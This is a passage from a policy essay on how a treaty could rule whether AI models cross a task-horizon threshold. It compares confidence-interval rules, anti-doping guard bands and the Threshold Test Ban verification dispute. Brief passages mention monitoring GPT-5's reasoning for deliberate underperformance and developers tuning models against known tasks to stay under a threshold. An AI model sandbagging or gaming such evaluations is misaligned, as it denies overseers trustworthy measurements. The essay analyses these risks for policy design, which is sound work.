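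Suppose the frontier stood at 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. With an interval of a factor of two each way, the two-month threshold would be declared crossed in about July 2027 under the upper-bound rule, October 2027 under the point-estimate rule and February 2028 under the lower-bound rule. If the interval had the same proportions as Opus 4.6's, the dates would range from February 2027 to March 2028. The choice of rule would matter about as much as the choice between working and calendar months.

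These dates assume that the trend continues. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the statistical model for horizons doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth is only an observed pattern. Near T, the horizon could also take much more or less than 3.6 months to double, because the difficulty of tasks for AI systems doesn't rise evenly with their length.

Horizons also grow in jumps. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate for it was more than twice as high. A jump of that size could take the frontier from just under T to beyond 2T in one release. The lower-bound rule would then add little delay, because no earlier model would have crossed T.

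Opus 4.6's interval is lopsided, so the lower-bound rule would be about four months late but the upper-bound rule about nine months early. Widening both sides of the interval by a factor of 1.5, to allow for the choice of curve, adds two months to both the delay and the lead.

When the interval is lopsided, the formula and the published ends can also give different rulings. For Opus 4.6, the single value s = 0.64 would give a symmetric range of about 3.4 to 42 hours, instead of the published 5.3 to 66. If T were 5 hours, the published lower end would be above it and the formula's would be below. The upper ends would differ in the same way if T were 50 hours. A treaty should therefore specify the ends of an interval calculated by a named method, and use s only for planning.

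Even then, the dates depend on how the interval is calculated. METR uses the middle 95% of its resampled horizons, and for Opus 4.6 the top of that range is 5.5 times the original estimate. But if resampled tasks can produce a figure 5.5 times too high, the original tasks may have done so too, which suggests that the interval should extend further below the estimate than above it. An interval built this way is called a basic bootstrap interval. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, it would run from about 2.2 to 27 hours. The lower-bound rule would then be nine months late instead of four, and the upper-bound rule four months early instead of nine. METR's method is common, and neither is clearly better when there are so few long tasks. The parties would have to choose one before they saw the results.

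### The rules applied to a 16-hour threshold

METR's published estimates show how much the rulings can differ. Suppose an agreement had set T at 16 hours in late 2025. Each cell in the table gives the ruling and the number it is based on. The dates come from the update log on METR's time-horizon page.

| Model and date of the estimate | Lower-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
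| Claude Opus 4.5, 19 December 2025 | no (1 h 49 min) | no (4 h 49 min) | yes (20 h 25 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 3 March 2026 | no (5.3 h) | no (12 h) | yes (66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 8 May 2026 | no (8.5 h) | unclear (at least 16 h) | yes (55 h) |

The upper-bound rule would have started the halt almost five months before the point-estimate rule could have. None of these models would have triggered a halt under the lower-bound rule. The point-estimate rule doesn't settle whether Mythos Preview crossed the threshold, because METR published only a minimum, which equals the threshold. If the agreement's wording were "reaches 16 hours", the body would have to declare a crossing. If it were "exceeds 16 hours", the body would need a figure that METR didn't consider reliable enough to publish.

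The December declaration would have been hard to defend. The point estimate was less than a third of the threshold, and on METR's next, larger task suite even the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was below 16 hours. The body would have had to withdraw the declaration and then make it again for Opus 4.6.

With T at 60 hours, the upper-bound rule would require the body to declare a crossing for Opus 4.6, whose interval reaches 66 hours, but not for Mythos Preview, whose interval stops at 55. Yet Mythos Preview has both a higher estimate and a higher lower bound. An upper bound can be high because the model is capable or because the test is poor, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two. The lower-bound rule has the opposite weakness, since a poor test can keep the lower bound low even when the model is very capable.

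### Guard bands and the anti-doping rules

Inspectors have long had to decide whether a product or a driver is within a limit when their instruments are imprecise. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which writes measurement guidance for international standards and scientific bodies, published a guide to such decisions in 2012, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (JCGM 106). A "guard band", in the guide's terms, is the safety margin between the legal limit and the value that triggers action. Under "guarded acceptance", a product passes only if its measurement is inside the limit by more than this margin, which corresponds to the upper-bound rule. Under "guarded rejection", the inspector acts only if the measurement is outside the limit by more than the margin, which corresponds to the lower-bound rule. "Simple acceptance" uses no guard band and corresponds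 to the point-estimate rule.

The guide illustrates guarded rejection with a speeding ticket. The limit is 100 km/h, the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was over the limit, so they should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. The same principle applies to horizons, but with an s of 0.354, a ruling body that wanted the same assurance would need a point estimate about three times the threshold, or about 1,040 hours for a T of 350 hours. Its guard band would be more than one and a half doublings wide, compared with 7% for the police.

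The World Anti-Doping Agency applies a lower-bound rule. For substances that athletes may have in their urine in limited amounts, its technical document on decision limits sets a threshold and a higher decision limit, and a laboratory reports a violation only if the measured concentration exceeds the decision limit. Salbutamol, an asthma drug, has a threshold of 1,000 nanograms per millilitre. The largest standard uncertainty that the agency permits a laboratory is 100, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives a guard band of about 165. Adding this to the threshold and rounding gives a decision limit of 1,200. An athlete at exactly the threshold therefore has less than a 5% chance of a positive finding through measurement error alone.

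The agency calculates the guard band from the largest uncertainty it permits, not from the uncertainty of the laboratory that tested the sample, so an athlete faces the same decision limit everywhere. A careless laboratory can't widen the guard band, because it must show that its uncertainty is within the maximum before it may report results.

Anti-doping laboratories have two advantages over a horizon evaluator. Their uncertainty is small enough that a margin of 20% is sufficient, and they can check it by preparing a sample with a known amount of salbutamol and seeing how far off their reading is. Nobody can build an AI model with a known horizon, so an evaluator can calculate s from the tasks it has but can't check it this way. The anti-doping rules are good evidence that states and sports bodies will accept a published guard band, but not that anyone would accept one as large as a factor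 of two.

### A margin tied to the interval or fixed in advance

A margin tied to each model's own interval keeps one error rate constant. Under the lower-bound rule, a model exactly at T has a 2.5% chance of a false declaration whether s is 0.2 or 0.6, provided that s is right. The margin shrinks as measurement improves, so the parties don't have to renegotiate it.

But the margin under the lower-bound rule also grows when measurement gets worse, which gives developers a reason to make it worse. Suppose METR estimates a model's horizon at 2.5 times T. If the interval extends by a factor of two each way, its lower bound is above T and the rule leads to a declaration. With an s of 0.64 and a symmetric interval, the estimate would have to reach 3.5 times T, so the developer may carry on. A developer in that position gains by refusing access to private tasks or declining to fund long ones. The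 upper-bound rule reverses the incentive, because a narrower interval postpones the halt, so developers would want the long tasks that METR finds expensive to build. This is an advantage of the upper-bound rule, though a single company can't easily fix a suite on which every model is hard to measure.

With a fixed margin, the treaty sets the factor, so that a crossing is declared when the estimate exceeds 2T, for example, or T/2. The width of the interval then has no effect on the ruling, but the error rates still depend on it. If the margin is a factor of two above T, a model exactly at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of a false declaration when s is 0.354 and a 14% chance when s is 0.64. If better tasks halved s to 0.177, the chance would be practically zero, but the body would be waiting 3.6 months when a margin of 1.8 months would be enough to keep the chance at 2.5%.

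Lowering the threshold has the same effect as keeping it and applying a downward margin. A treaty that sets the limit at 175 hours and uses the point estimate produces the same rulings as one that sets it at 350 hours with a downward margin of a factor of two. The lower limit is easier to explain and leaves less to argue about, but it hides the margin. A negotiator may later treat 175 hours as the level at which the danger begins and ask for a safety margin below it, or a developer may ask for the benefit of the doubt above it. Writing down both numbers, as the anti-doping rules do, prevents the parties from counting the margin twice or cancelling it by accident.

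The anti-doping arrangement suggests a combination that seems better than either pure version. The treaty would fix the margin at a factor of two and require evaluators to achieve an s of at most 0.354 before their estimate counts. Developers would gain nothing from a vague measurement, and the choice of tasks would never produce an error rate above 2.5% at the threshold. However, for a model as hard to measure as Opus 4.6, evaluators would need about 65 unrelated tasks with lengths near T. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 (s = 0.64) and Mythos Preview (s = 0.48) would not have met the requirement. The treaty would have to say whether training may continue until evaluators meet it, and that provision would decide more cases than the margin does.

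### When the threshold is longer than the test tasks

All three rules assume that the suite contains tasks both shorter and longer than T. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, so for a threshold of 350 hours the body would be comparing T with an extrapolation.

Suppose a model passes 90% of its runs on 30-hour tasks. On a logistic curve with slope β, its horizon is 30 × 9^(1/β) hours. With a β of 0.6, about the value for Opus 4.6, that is roughly 1,170 hours, more than three times the threshold. With a β of 1.2, it is 187 hours, just over half the threshold. The evidence about long tasks is the same in both cases; only the slope differs, and it comes mainly from how the model performed on much shorter tasks.

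The bounds do not guard against false alarms from extrapolation, because they come from refitting the same curve. If a model passed every run of every task, every resampled suite would also contain only successes, and neither the original fit nor any refit would give a finite estimate. Read literally, all three rules would then require a declaration for any T, even one of fifty years. This includes the lower-bound rule, which is meant to prevent false alarms, because every resample would put the horizon above T. The evaluators would have learned only that the model can do tasks of up to 30 hours.

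Dropping the logistic formula avoids the false precision but may leave the body without a horizon estimate. In a March note for METR, Barry combined a method that assumes no formula with simulated noise in the human times. Some of the fitted curves for Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%, and the note gives no adjusted horizon for that method. Nguyen and Fithian's definition of the true horizon also requires the success rate to fall steadily as tasks get longer and to pass through 50%. If the rate levels off at 60% for long tasks, there is no 50% horizon to compare with T.

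To deal with this, an agreement could allow a ruling only when the suite includes enough tasks both shorter and longer than T, and have the body report "at least 30 hours" when it doesn't. That finding would be true but of limited use for a two-month threshold. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes almost 13 months to grow from 30 hours to the threshold's 350. A body that halted training at the limit of its tests would therefore stop more than a year early, and one that waited for an estimate it could trust would depend on somebody building the longer tasks within that year.

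## A treaty limit measured to within a factor of two: the Threshold Test Ban

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union observed this limit from 1976 to 1990, although American seismologists said they could estimate yields only to within a factor of two. At 95% confidence, a factor of two corresponds to a log standard error of 0.354, the same as in the earlier horizon examples. The treaty had no body to rule on violations, so each government judged the other, and they had not agreed on what measurement would prove a violation.

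The choice of a 150-kiloton limit had little to do with seismology. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the American offer because the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The treaty limit took effect only at the end of March 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test larger warheads for their next generation of missiles, and errors near the limit seemed less important. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted yield estimates accurate only to within a factor of two because they reasoned that a sustained programme of oversized tests would be detected and that a single one would gain the Soviet Union little.

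### From ground motion to kilotons

The fastest seismic waves from an underground explosion, called P waves, travel through the body of the Earth to stations thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists convert the size of the recorded wave to a magnitude, m, on a logarithmic scale, and use explosions of known yield to relate m to the yield Y in kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives a relationship of the form

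m = a + b log₁₀ Y + c

where a and b come from past tests and c corrects for the geology of the test site. If c is too small by d, the inferred yield is too large by a factor of 10^(d/b).

The United States took its known yields from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet test therefore produced a magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher than a Nevada test of the same yield.

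The American values of a and b for P waves are classified, but the Office of Technology Assessment printed a formula for another kind of wave, which travels through the Earth's crust. Near 150 kilotons, that formula implies a b of about 0.76. With that value, an analyst who ignored a shift of 0.35 units would multiply the yield by 10^(0.35/0.76), or 2.9, and report a legal test of 150 kilotons as one of about 430. An error of 0.1 in the correction would add 35% to the estimated yield. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island without Nevada's hot rock, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

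Using more stations would not have solved the problem, because averaging reduces the scatter between stations but not the shift caused by the difference in rock. An error shared by all of METR's human times would likewise shift every horizon. Seismologists could still estimate the shift without knowing any Soviet yields, because surface waves largely bypass the hot rock. They compared P waves with surface waves from the same explosions and found that North American tests had weaker P waves than Eurasian tests with equally strong surface waves.

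### The finding of a likely violation

Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology. But it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields. If the right correction was 0.35 and b was 0.76, applying only half of it would give a 150-kiloton test an estimated yield of about 255 kilotons.

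The panel had in effect built a safety margin into the estimate. Like the margin in an upper-bound rule, it makes missed violations less likely, which is defensible if missing a violation is the worse error. But anyone who treats the result as a best estimate will see violations where there may be none.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress on Soviet compliance (Reagan Library, 1984). It called the evidence on the 150-kiloton limit ambiguous and said it had reached no definitive conclusion, but it found that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations". The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published two months later, dropped the word "likely" and referred to "Soviet violations". The administration repeated its finding in 1985 and in March 1987. That December, Reagan wrote in *Letter to the Speaker of the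 House of Representatives and the President* (1987) that the finding stood because studies meant to improve the evidence were still unfinished.

The suspicion rested on two observations. First, several Soviet tests had higher P-wave magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, though the difference in rock would also produce this. Second, the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly after the treaty's first two years, and some people inferred that the earlier tests had been at the limit and the later ones above it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted other explanations, including that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

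The critics van der Vink and Paine blame the accusations on the inadequate correction. This explains the estimates of the late 1970s better than a finding repeated in 1987, because the government had increased the correction several times by then. The way officials treated uncertainty also mattered. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency told Congress that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so. The director gave this as the reason for judging Soviet violations likely, which treats a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of violation.

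### What the whole spread of estimates showed

A country that tests exactly at a limit will appear to exceed it about half the time. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union exploded 20 devices of exactly 150 kilotons, a method accurate to a factor of two would have a 92% chance of putting at least one at 225 kilotons or more. The highest readings are therefore weak evidence of a violation, so the Office looked at the whole record.

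Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. All the estimates were within the 90% confidence level expected if the true yields were 150 kilotons or less. The Office also cited statistical studies by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, which concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

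Yield estimates that cluster below a limit are good evidence that a country is observing some limit, but weaker evidence of what that limit is, because changing the correction shifts all the estimates together. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated yields for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, the P waves gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. If b was 0.76, a correction of 0.25 would have raised that average above 200. The case for Soviet compliance therefore depended as much on the geological evidence for the correction as on the pattern of the tests.

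The Office also objected to how the Defense Department had described the uncertainty to Senate committees in 1987. A department witness said that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability", a true yield as high as 300. But a 300-kiloton test has less than 1 chance in 40 of giving an estimate of 150 or below. The Office put the chance of two such tests both giving estimates that low at 1 in 1,600, and of three at 1 in 64,000.

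The figures for two and three tests hold only if the errors are independent. The Office itself attributed most of the uncertainty at the Soviet site to the geological correction, which would be wrong in the same direction each time. Repeated cheating was therefore riskier than the Defense Department implied, but less risky than 1 in 64,000 suggests.

The Office compared the treaty to a speed limit, which police enforce with some tolerance. On that basis, it would take an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. A method accurate to a factor of two would put a test of exactly 150 kilotons above 185 about 28% of the time, compared with about 6% for a method accurate to a factor of 1.3. The suggested tolerance therefore suits a calibrated site much better than the uncalibrated one in dispute.

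Van der Vink directed the Office's study, so his article with Paine is not independent support for it. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the article favours a complete test ban. Reagan administration witnesses called the study flawed, but according to the article they supplied no technical evidence when a congressional committee asked for it.

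### One or two slight breaches a year

The two governments had also agreed to tolerate some real breaches. As FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* recounts, the Soviet Union raised a possible "mistakes" understanding in the spring of 1974, because designers can't predict the exact yield of a new device. In talks in 1974 and 1976, the two sides agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. Such breaches would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to check that it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

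This understanding covers a test that really did exceed 150 kilotons because the device was more powerful than its designers expected. A guard band allows for measurement error, so it covers a legal test that only appears to exceed the limit. The two cases can look the same from abroad. The understanding also doesn't define "slight", and the other side can't see the plans that would show whether a breach was unintended. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a country could risk one or two tests slightly above the limit and explain them away. It advised choosing a threshold at which a small excess would not matter much.

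A horizon agreement would benefit from a similar provision for slight, unintended breaches, since developers can't predict a model's horizon exactly before training it. But unlike a nuclear test, a model that exceeds the threshold can still be used afterwards. The provision would therefore need a rule for what happens to the model. For example, the developer might be allowed to keep it but not to use it to train a successor. The provision would also need a definition of "slight". If only a few frontier models appear each year, allowing two breaches a year could exempt most of them.

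### On-site measurement and the joint experiment

Reagan called for new verification terms based on CORRTEX, an on-site technique. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. The administration said the method would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons, and that figure became the new standard for adequate verification. Many people suspected that officials had chosen this standard because CORRTEX could meet it, since a factor of two had been acceptable in 1974.

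The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could do about as well. At the Nevada site, P waves alone gave yields to within a factor of 1.45, and two other seismic measures gave them to within factors of 1.74 and 2.13. A weighted average of all three was accurate to within a factor of 1.33 because their random errors were independent. At the Soviet site, the same combination would be accurate only to within a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 until the two countries had calibrated it with explosions of known yield. Combining methods reduces only random error, so a wrong geological correction would still bias the estimate.

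In 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's test site as part of a joint experiment. Van der Vink and Paine report that CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. The State Department declared the test within the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. Since 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140, the readings don't conflict. American officials treated the excess as measurement error, as the critics wanted them to do with Soviet readings slightly above 150.

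Calibration data also came from outside the joint experiment. The two governments had already exchanged data on past tests in June 1988, and in 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded suitable waves from four of these explosions, and all four fitted the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Four explosions are a small sample, but the station was far away and the signals were weak, so the result supports the Office's view of what calibrated seismology could do.

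In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped repeating the finding of "likely" violations and wrote only that past evidence had "suggested" that some tests exceeded the limit. The two countries agreed on new protocols in June, and the Senate consented unanimously in September. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. Its new protocol lets each country measure yields on site for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, inspect the site for those planned to exceed 35, and use seismic monitoring.

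The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the ratification to the success of the joint experiments. The experiments probably helped, but the end of the Cold War had also made each side more willing to admit the other's scientists. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so it never tested under the new protocol.

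### What carries over to a task horizon

The 1974 protocol required each side to supply yields and other data for two tests in each geologically distinct area for calibration, but only after ratification. Senators withheld consent partly because they doubted the yield estimates, which delayed the data that would have improved them. The parties to a horizon agreement could avoid this problem by testing a common set of existing models and settling any corrections before the agreement takes effect. They should also keep the point estimate as accurate as possible and state any safety margin separately, to avoid repeating the confusion over the half-correction.

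Calibration can do less for a horizon, though. A kiloton is 10¹² calories of energy, and although experts can disagree about which energy to count, an explosion's yield does not depend on the seismograph. Chemical analysis of the radioactive products can measure that yield to within about 10%, so seismologists have something to check their formula against. A horizon has no such reference, because the choice of tasks is part of its definition. If a model's measured horizon is 300 hours on one suite and 600 on another, one suite may be biased, or the model may be better at the second kind of task. Running the same models on both suites gives a conversion between them but doesn't show which figure is right.

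Defining T as a score on one named suite avoids that question, but the seismic case suggests a drawback. If the treaty had limited P-wave magnitude to that of a 150-kiloton test in Nevada, instead of limiting yield, nobody would have needed a correction to decide whether a test was legal. But with a shift of 0.35 and a b of 0.76, the Soviet Union would have had to stop at about 52 kilotons in Kazakhstan, while the United States could have tested at 150. Similarly, a suite that happens to favour one company's models would set a stricter limit for that company. The parties should therefore check a suite for such differences before writing it into the agreement.

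Random error may also deter AI developers less than it deterred countries. The Office argued that a country planning an illegal test couldn't rely on random error, because a 300-kiloton explosion was as likely to be measured too high as too low. An AI developer can run its model on similar tasks before the official evaluation to learn roughly what the result will be. If it also has the official tasks, it can find out almost exactly and adjust the model until the estimate falls below the threshold. Keeping the tasks private would restore some of the uncertainty that a country faced before a nuclear test.

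## Who has to prove the case

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not specify what to assume while the seismic evidence was inconclusive. American officials wanted proof of compliance, but a Soviet official could equally have demanded proof of a violation.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that stands until the evidence refutes it. Under the lower-bound rule, a body assumes that the threshold T has not been crossed, and it needs evidence that would be surprising if the true horizon were T or less to declare a crossing. Under the upper-bound rule, the body assumes that the threshold has been crossed, and the crossing stands unless the developer has evidence that would be surprising if the true horizon were T or more. The choice of bound therefore determines who has the burden of proof. In the general formula, the sign of k represents this choice, and its size determines how strong the evidence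 must be.

Suppose T is 350 hours and evaluators estimate a model's horizon at 300 hours, with an interval from 150 to 600. The data are consistent with the model being either below or above the threshold. Training therefore continues if the body presumes that the model is below the threshold, and stops if it presumes that the model is above it. When a developer refuses all testing, the interval is in effect infinitely wide, so training always continues under the first presumption and always stops under the second.

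The point-estimate rule resembles the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. It favours neither side as long as there is an estimate, but it still needs a burden of proof for ties and missing estimates, as with Claude Mythos Preview and a 16-hour threshold.

If the body halts training by default because a developer failed to prove that its model was below T, it can truthfully announce only that the question is open, not that the model has probably crossed T.

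### Machine parts and groundwater

ISO 14253-1, an international standard first published in 1998, sets such a rule for buyers and sellers of manufactured parts. Measurement uncertainty counts against whoever is trying to prove that a part meets or fails its specification. Suppose a shaft may be at most 50 millimetres thick and the measurement uncertainty is 0.01 millimetres. A supplier who wants to prove that the shaft conforms must measure no more than 49.99 millimetres, while a customer who wants to reject it must measure at least 50.01. A measurement between those values, such as 50.00, is not enough to prove either claim.

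A wholesaler could be unable either to return the shaft to the factory or to prove to the next buyer that it conforms. A government could face the same problem under a horizon agreement. Its treaty partners might require it to prove that a national company's model is below T, while its own courts would let it stop the company only on proof that the model is above T. With an estimate near T, the government could prove neither. To avoid this, the parties would have to write the international burden of proof into their domestic laws.

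The US Environmental Protection Agency uses both presumptions in turn. Its 2009 guidance on groundwater statistics, for sites that handle hazardous waste, treats a site as clean until monitoring shows otherwise. An analyst finds a violation if the lower confidence limit on the average concentration is above a fixed standard. Once a clean-up is under way, the presumption reverses, and the operator has to get the upper confidence limit below the standard.

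If the limit is 5 micrograms per litre and the interval runs from 3 to 9, a site with no proven violation stays in compliance, while one already under clean-up has to continue cleaning up, even though the water may be identical. This difference is reasonable because a site with a proven leak is more likely to be contaminated than one without. It also stops a site from moving in and out of violation with each set of samples.

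### "Cannot rule out" in 2025

AI developers have already accepted the burden of proof in some cases. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which are stronger measures against theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated them because it could not clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring them. It had not determined that the model had crossed it. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met its definition of High by being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm.

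Both decisions follow the logic of the upper-bound rule, though neither used a number or an interval. They are limited precedents for presuming a crossing, because each company was judging its own product and had to add some security and filtering but could keep the product. Neither decision shows that a developer would accept the same presumption if it led to a halt.

METR took a related approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. It named time horizons that would concern it and argued that GPT-5's, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 4.5 hours, was well below them. This kind of argument needs more than an upper bound, because a capable model can still score low. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), automated monitoring of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident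 that the measurements weren't misleading. METR warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

### What happened when the tests ran out

A test can rule out a capability only while models still fail it. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to show that earlier models were below its next research threshold. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and reported that all 16 said no. The researchers were judging their own employer's product, and even if they were a random sample of a large staff, their answers would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of that staff saying yes.

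Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, in arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was too small and poorly framed, and that its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

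If Anthropic had carried the burden of proof before a ruling body and submitted only its own evidence, it would probably have lost, even though METR believed the model was safe in this respect. The lack of public reports would not have helped Anthropic if the body ruled before release, because such evidence accumulates only afterward.

Anthropic has since rebuilt its policy around periodic risk reports. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February includes rules for redaction and external review, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. A risk report can draw on many kinds of evidence and doesn't depend on one test that a model must fail. But it replaces a fairly mechanical question with a judgment about whether an argument is good enough, so it matters more who decides.

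The policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated one for automated AI research. Cotra notes that it requires the pace of progress to double and the acceleration to be "plausibly attributable" to AI. The word "plausibly" puts a light burden of proof on anyone who argues that AI is the cause. The wording sets no standard of proof for whether progress has doubled, which is the part in dispute.

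The August report put the speed-up below a factor of two, though according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed by the standard Anthropic had applied to Opus 4 a year earlier, but it was not enough under a point-estimate rule.

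METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR later used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold is 2, it has been crossed under the upper-bound rule but not under the lower-bound or point-estimate rules. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit about equally well. The data therefore can't settle whether the threshold was crossed, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

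Little depended on whether the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic describing the threshold as "a potential early warning" and not as evidence that the danger has arrived. Anthropic plans to have completed certain precautions by the time models reach it, such as ambitious security research and AI-assisted review of logs from all its critical development work. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A treaty could prevent this by applying any change to the threshold only to models that evaluators have not yet tested.

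Some tests may still help rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz describes CoBench, which asks a model to diagnose research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, and its best internal model scored 62.8%. The gap suggests that the model falls short, but Anthropic holds the problems and chose the 85% figure. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November can also measure abilities further beyond those of current models, although a developer or a rival could dispute the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

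### Who holds the evidence and who pays for more

Whoever has the burden of proof needs access to the evidence, and most of it belongs to the developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had unusually good access for the industry, but Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models.

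Evidence from a developer's internal models can change the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and, in his view, makes that reading untenable. An outside body that had to prove a crossing from public models would therefore have had a weaker case than the developer's own files supported.

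A noisy test protects developers under the lower-bound rule but leads to a halt under the upper-bound rule, which favours putting the burden of proof on developers. Under the upper-bound rule, those who want a halt would gain by delaying better tests. They have fewer means of doing so than developers, though a government with a vote on the test suite could refuse to approve new tasks.

The rule also determines who will want to pay for measurement. If specialists cost $300 an hour, the 91,000 hours of human testing needed for a two-month threshold would cost roughly $27 million. Under the upper-bound rule, narrowing an interval like that of Opus 4.6 to a factor of two each way would raise the estimate at which the halt begins from 100 hours to 175. At the present doubling time, that would allow almost three more months of training, for which a frontier developer would gladly pay $27 million.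 Under the lower-bound rule, the same testing would bring the halt forward by almost three months, and the ruling body or governments that want the earlier halt would have to pay for it.

A single developer might still hold back from paying for the tasks, because its rivals could use them as well. A fee on every developer near the threshold would solve this. More money can't speed up the work much, however, because one person working full time needs about two months for a single attempt at a 350-hour task. The work therefore has to begin well before any model is close to the threshold.

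Carrying the burden of proof also gives a developer an incentive to underestimate the task horizon, because a low estimate is a cheaper way to bring the upper bound below T than a more precise measurement. The developer should therefore pay for the tests but not run them, and the body should accept an upper bound only with the kind of assurances METR sought for GPT-5.

The best argument against putting the burden of proof on the developer is that even an honest developer may be unable to show that its model is below T. If the model passes every task in the suite, the presumption of crossing effectively bans models that can do the longest test tasks, which may be far shorter than T. An agreement that puts the burden on developers should therefore require the body to maintain a suite that can show when a model is below T. Otherwise, the parties should acknowledge that they have agreed to a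 lower threshold.

### Precaution in international law

The usual legal argument for making developers prove safety is the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Principle 15 doesn't assign the burden of proof, and lawyers have argued ever since over whether it implies a reversed burden.

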